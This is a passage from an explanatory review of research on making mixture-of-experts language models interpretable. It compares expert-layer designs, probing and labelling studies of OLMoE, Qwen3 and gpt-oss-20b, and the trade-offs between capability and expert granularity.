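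The new layer and the transcoder are nearly equal in computation as well as parameters. For GPT-2, the new layer needs about 21 million multiplications per token and the transcoder about 19 million, as calculated from their dimensions. The original layer has 4.7 million weights and uses each of them once per token. The new layer has eight times as many weights and takes about four and a half times the computation, mostly in a router that scores 21,490 experts. The researchers acknowledge how much computation the router needs. They also replaced only one layer at a time, so their results don't show how much error would accumulate if every layer were replaced.

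The Mixture of Decoders paper claims only to match existing methods on interpretability. One test checked whether single experts could identify concepts such as the topic of a news article, the language of a text or the profession in a biography, across 34 tasks. A second test strengthened one expert at a time, and two language models judged whether the generated texts shared a theme and remained fluent. Mixture of Decoders was competitive with transcoders in both tests.

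These tests show when an expert is active and roughly what it promotes. They reveal less about how it computes its output, because every expert works on the same dense hidden vector, whose neurons are as hard to interpret as before. A transcoder is easier to interpret in this respect because each of its neurons always adds the same vector. The layers also tended to develop an expert that was active for every token, though they weren't designed to, and this expert has the same drawback for interpretability as a shared expert. The layers could be trained without one, but they performed slightly worse.

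### An individual's project

The 2026 LessWrong post *Interpretable by Construction* describes one person's attempt to build on PEER and Monet. The goal is a language model made of many small experts whose contributions can each be read directly, much like the features that researchers extract with sparse autoencoders. The model routes each token first to pools of experts and then to tiny experts within those pools. Up to 12 tiny experts per layer can be active for a token.

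So far, the pools have come to specialize in areas such as code, biomedical text and academic citations, without labels. The author describes the project as a bet and says plainly that the model is not yet interpretable in the intended sense. Three problems remain unsolved:

- Individual experts are not shown to be monosemantic. Knowing which text activates an expert is also different from knowing what it computes.
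- The author has not shown that an expert's function explains its effect on the model's behavior.
- All the models have under a billion parameters and trained for less than a day on one or two GPUs. The author would want to see the design work with at least 8 billion parameters before trusting that it scales.

The post calls the early trends promising but gives no losses or benchmark scores, so it contains no evidence about capability cost.

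A commenter raised an objection that applies to other designs trained to predict text with several small units active at once. Suppose one expert alone means "dog", another alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". Someone who tests the experts separately would find "dog" and "cat" but miss "bird". Training rewards such codes because they store more information in the same number of experts. The commenter suggested training the experts to imitate a fixed target instead, such as a larger model's predictions.

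In reply, the author proposed allowing fewer active experts and checking whether pairs are active together more often than chance would predict. If one expert is active on 2% of tokens and another on 3%, both would be active on 0.06% of tokens by chance. This check would produce false alarms because concepts often occur together, as "Paris" and "France" do. One would also have to check whether the pair has an effect that neither expert has alone.

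### The designs side by side

Only MoE-X has been compared on text with an ordinary MoE model of the same active and total size. The other gaps are measured against dense models or transcoders, and an efficient MoE model could perform much better than both.

| Design | Scale | Baseline | What was matched | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X, chess | 8 layers | Dense | Active parameters, but not total parameters or training | Loss 0.002 lower |
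| MoE-X, text | 180 and 555 million active parameters | Ordinary MoE | Active and total parameters | Loss 0.03 higher at the small size, about equal at the medium size |
| Multilinear MoE | 124 million parameters | Dense | Parameters and, nearly, computation | Loss 0.010 to 0.017 higher |
| Mixture of Decoders | One layer in models of up to 3 billion parameters | Transcoders | Parameters and, nearly, computation | Lower loss at every sparsity |
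| *Interpretable by Construction* | Under 1 billion parameters | None | – | Not reported |
| Monet, vertical | 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters | Dense | Training tokens and, within about 10%, parameters | 0.6 to 1.7 points lower on benchmarks |

Outside expert layers, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao and colleagues, reports that models with most weights forced to zero have circuits about 16 times smaller than those in dense models of comparable loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) says only that such models retain "some language modeling capability".

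## How interpretable the experts of ordinary efficient models are

Monet and MoE-X change the expert layer to make it easier to interpret. Such changes may be unnecessary if the models that developers already train for efficiency have interpretable experts. Developers would choose the most efficient granularity anyway, so interpretability at that granularity doesn't reduce capability. Interpretability reduces capability only if it requires smaller experts or another change that raises the loss.

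Most of the evidence comes from OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, whose granularities (G) are 8, 10.7 and 4. The best G is about 7 to 8 in Tencent's experiments and 16 to 24 in Ling's. OLMoE and Qwen3 therefore have experts of roughly the efficient size, while gpt-oss-20b's experts are larger.

### Single neurons

Herbst and colleagues compared six MoE models with six dense ones using k-sparse probing, which tests how many neurons it takes to detect a concept. They tested 58 concepts, including adjectives, function calls in code and the denominators of LaTeX fractions.

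1. They collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. When they probed an expert, they kept only the tokens that the router had sent to it.
2. They found the k neurons whose average activity differed most between examples and other tokens.
3. They trained a linear classifier on those k neurons with three quarters of the tokens and computed its F1 score on the rest.
4. They repeated this for every layer, and for every expert in the MoE models, and kept the best result.

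If one neuron identifies a concept as well as 64 do, that neuron is more or less dedicated to the concept. In the MoE models, a single neuron often came close to the best score, while dense models with similar numbers of active parameters needed more neurons. The gap was widest at k = 1. OLMoE also did clearly better than OLMo-7B, a dense model with about the same total parameters, so total parameter count does not explain its lead.

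However, the search favored the MoE models because they have more neurons to search. OLMoE has about a million expert neurons and OLMo-7B has 352,256 feed-forward neurons, so OLMoE's best neuron will tend to beat OLMo-7B's best even if both sets are equally polysemantic. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 13 times as many neurons as Qwen3-4B, a dense model from the same family.

Testing an expert only on the tokens routed to it also makes its task easier. A neuron that responds to both closing brackets and rivers looks monosemantic if the router never sends its expert tokens about rivers. This helps an observer who can see the router's choices, but the apparent monosemanticity is a property of the neuron and the router together. Filtering tokens this way can also unbalance the test. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, a classifier that always answers yes gets an F1 score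 of 0.95, so scores are comparable only if the filtered tokens are rebalanced.

### Sparsity or expert size

Sparser models had cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, did better than dense models but noticeably worse than Qwen3, which activates a sixteenth. Herbst and colleagues conclude that interpretability increases with sparsity. But Mixtral also has by far the largest experts, as the models' released configurations show:

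| Model | Routed experts active | Share active | Expert width | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25% | 14,336 | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 12.5% | 2,880 | 4 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 1,024 | 8 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B (Baidu) | 6 of 64 | 9.4% | 1,536 | 6.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (Zhipu AI) | 4 of 64 | 6.3% | 1,536 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.3% | 768 | 10.7 |

(ERNIE also has two shared experts and GLM has one.)

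These are finished models with different training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sparsity from that of expert size. A controlled test would train the same model several times, with its experts split more finely each time, then probe each version.

The toy networks of Chaudhari and colleagues come closest to such a test. The researchers divided the same 20 hidden dimensions among more and smaller experts, and superposition fell. They emphasize the ratio of active to total experts, but that ratio stayed between 20% and 25% here, so it can't explain the trend. In other toy experiments, they lowered the ratio by keeping one expert active and raising the total from one to two or three, and superposition generally fell again.

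Neither came close to removing superposition. The researchers trained 100 toy networks, each with ten experts of ten dimensions, to represent 100 features. With ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature without interference, 387 represented one, and only 14 represented three or more. The researchers also describe a theoretical network without superposition, which has a separate expert for each possible combination of active features. With 100 features and five active at a time, it would need about 75 million experts.

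### Labels for whole experts

An expert whose 768 neurons each respond to a single concept could still handle 768 unrelated concepts, so probes of single neurons show little about whole experts. Herbst and colleagues tested whole experts separately. For each expert, they collected the 40 short passages in which it changed the token's vector most. One language model wrote a one-sentence description from 20 of the passages. Another used the description to tell ten of the remaining passages from ten that activated other experts in the layer.

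Most experts in the tested layers of OLMoE, ERNIE and Qwen3 had F1 scores above 0.8. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. The researchers conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects.

They also used only the descriptions to write new sentences that should activate particular OLMoE experts. In most cases, the target expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. This is good evidence for the descriptions, because the router picks only 8 of 64 experts, so chance alone would select a given expert an eighth of the time. The control result is less informative, because the router left the expert out 80% of the time on sentences meant for other experts, while with an even load it would leave out any expert 87.5% of the time.

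A larger problem is that the descriptions cover only the text that activates an expert most strongly. The researchers scanned 2 million tokens, of which an average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000, and based each description on 20 passages of 32 tokens. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used the same labelling method but tested the descriptions on any text that activated the expert. The F1 score was only 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b.

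Much of that drop comes from the harder test. A scorer that always answers yes gets 0.67 on the original test, where half the passages are positive, but 0.26 on the new one, where 15% are. The new scorer also had stricter instructions. But 0.31 is not far above 0.26, so a description of an OLMoE expert's peaks poorly predicts when the router will pick it.

One reason may be that the experts cover several topics. Lasy and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on OLMoE, used existing ones for gpt-oss-20b, and found the 20 features that best predict when the router picks each expert. They then sorted descriptions of these features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single topic, its 20 features would all be in one cluster, and if they were a random selection, they would be spread over 16.6 on average. The actual averages were 10.8 for OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 for a late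 layer of gpt-oss-20b. One expert, for example, responded both to instructions for the C compiler and to herbs and spices. (The count may exaggerate the variety, because neighboring topics such as anatomy and disease can end up in different clusters.)

They suggest that training favors such mixtures. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without much interference. The balancing penalty may add to this, because when a batch covers only a few topics, the router has to spread each of them over many experts to keep the load even.

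Experts with several topics can still be described. When the researchers built each description from 45 autoencoder features, the F1 score rose to 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b. The descriptions are longer, and the method requires training autoencoders, but it doesn't change the model.

### A million features and 128 experts

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured what each expert contributes rather than when the router picks it. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,048,576 features on the output of each of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, and a feature's activation is a linear function of that output plus a constant, so they could divide the activation, apart from the constant, exactly among the experts. If three experts supply 6, 3 and 1 of a feature's activation of 10, their shares are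 60%, 30% and 10%.

The researchers averaged these shares over 1.5 billion tokens, leaving out negative contributions, and called an expert dominant for a feature if its share was at least 20%.

| Layer (of 48) | No dominant expert | Exactly one | Exactly two | Average features per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0% | 57.4% | 32.5% | 10,786 |
| 30 | 13.6% | 62.1% | 23.0% | 9,170 |
| 46 | 3.7% | 56.7% | 36.0% | 11,439 |

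Most features depend mainly on one or two experts, although eight are active for each token. Uneven router weights don't fully explain this. In layer 30, the highest-weighted expert gets 23% of the total weight on average, while the largest contributor to a feature supplies 51% of its activation.

A feature can have exactly one dominant expert even if that expert's share is only 25%, as long as no other expert reaches 20%. Switching off the dominant expert might then leave most of the feature's activation in place. The autoencoders also fail to reproduce 8% to 25% of the variance in the layers' outputs, and the results come from a single model.

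Each expert dominates about 10,000 features. Some experts' features have a clear theme. GPT-5.5 judged that 87% of a sample of one expert's features concerned Java programming, compared with 2% of features sampled from the other experts. For another expert, 78% of features concerned geometry. But other experts mix topics. Expert 72 combines algorithms with exercise and health, and the labels of others include "Python competitive programming and Star Wars" and "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics".

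Zhuo and colleagues emphasize specialization and Lasy and colleagues emphasize mixture, but their findings are compatible because an expert can spend most of its capacity on one subfield while also handling several unrelated topics. Qwen3's smaller experts may be more specialized than those of OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, but the two studies can't confirm this because they used different methods.

### Sequences of experts

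Combining an existing model's experts across layers can also give finer categories. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, recorded the highest-scoring expert for each token in nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b. With 32 experts per layer, about 3.5 × 10¹³ sequences are possible. Tokens with the same sequence often had related meanings, even in different languages. One group contained the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald's.

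The evidence for this is mostly examples. A related test clustered tokens by the part of their vectors that the router can read, and separately by the part it can't. At least 95% of the clusters of each kind were interpretable. A sample of ten tokens from a cluster contained an average of 4.3 different ones when the clusters came from the router's part, and 1.1 when they came from the other part, so the router seems to group words by function and not just by spelling.

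Sequences are more useful for observing a model than for changing it, because each expert belongs to a vast number of sequences and switching off that expert affects them all.

### What would need finer experts

Researchers can often tell which subfield an expert in a model like Qwen3 is mainly used for, or which one or two experts produce most of a feature, without giving up any capability. The model's neurons are probably also easier to interpret than those of a dense model. But researchers would need a different model if they want each expert to represent a single concept.

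The experts of such a model would have to be very small. A layer of Qwen3 has 98,304 expert neurons, so even if every neuron were its own expert, each would have about 11 autoencoder features. Reducing the average to 100 features per expert would take about 10,500 experts with nine neurons each, a G of roughly 870 if total parameters stay the same. These figures depend on the size of the autoencoder, which the researchers chose, and many of its features are variants of one another. Lasy and colleagues say that making routing interpretable by using very many experts requires more experts than is compute-optimal. That may be true, but the scaling laws they cite don't cover experts this small.

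*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare test in this range, using three small models of width 768 trained on 10 billion tokens. The first is a standard MoE model with 768 experts of eight neurons each, which makes G = 384, and it activates 38 experts per token. In the second, called MoWE, each expert can write to only one of the 768 entries of the layer's output vector. The third is dense. A language model described each output entry from passages where that entry was strongly active. The readability score measures how well the description fits new passages for that entry compared with passages for other entries.

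| Model | Total parameters | Loss | Readability of output entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 104 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard MoE | 364 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| MoWE | 274 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |

With its layer of tiny experts, the standard model predicted text much better than a model with a dense layer at nearly equal compute. The researchers trained no coarser MoE model, so we can't tell whether larger experts would have done even better. Of the three models, the standard one had the least readable output entries, probably because all its experts write to the same entries. The readability score doesn't measure the experts themselves, which may still be specialized.

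MoWE's outputs are readable, but its loss is 0.20 higher than the standard MoE's, which removes about 85% of the standard MoE's advantage over the dense model. The restriction on MoWE's outputs may not account for the whole gap, because MoWE has a quarter fewer parameters and uses 3% less computation. Both models have the same number of experts with the same number of neurons, so expert size does not explain the higher loss.
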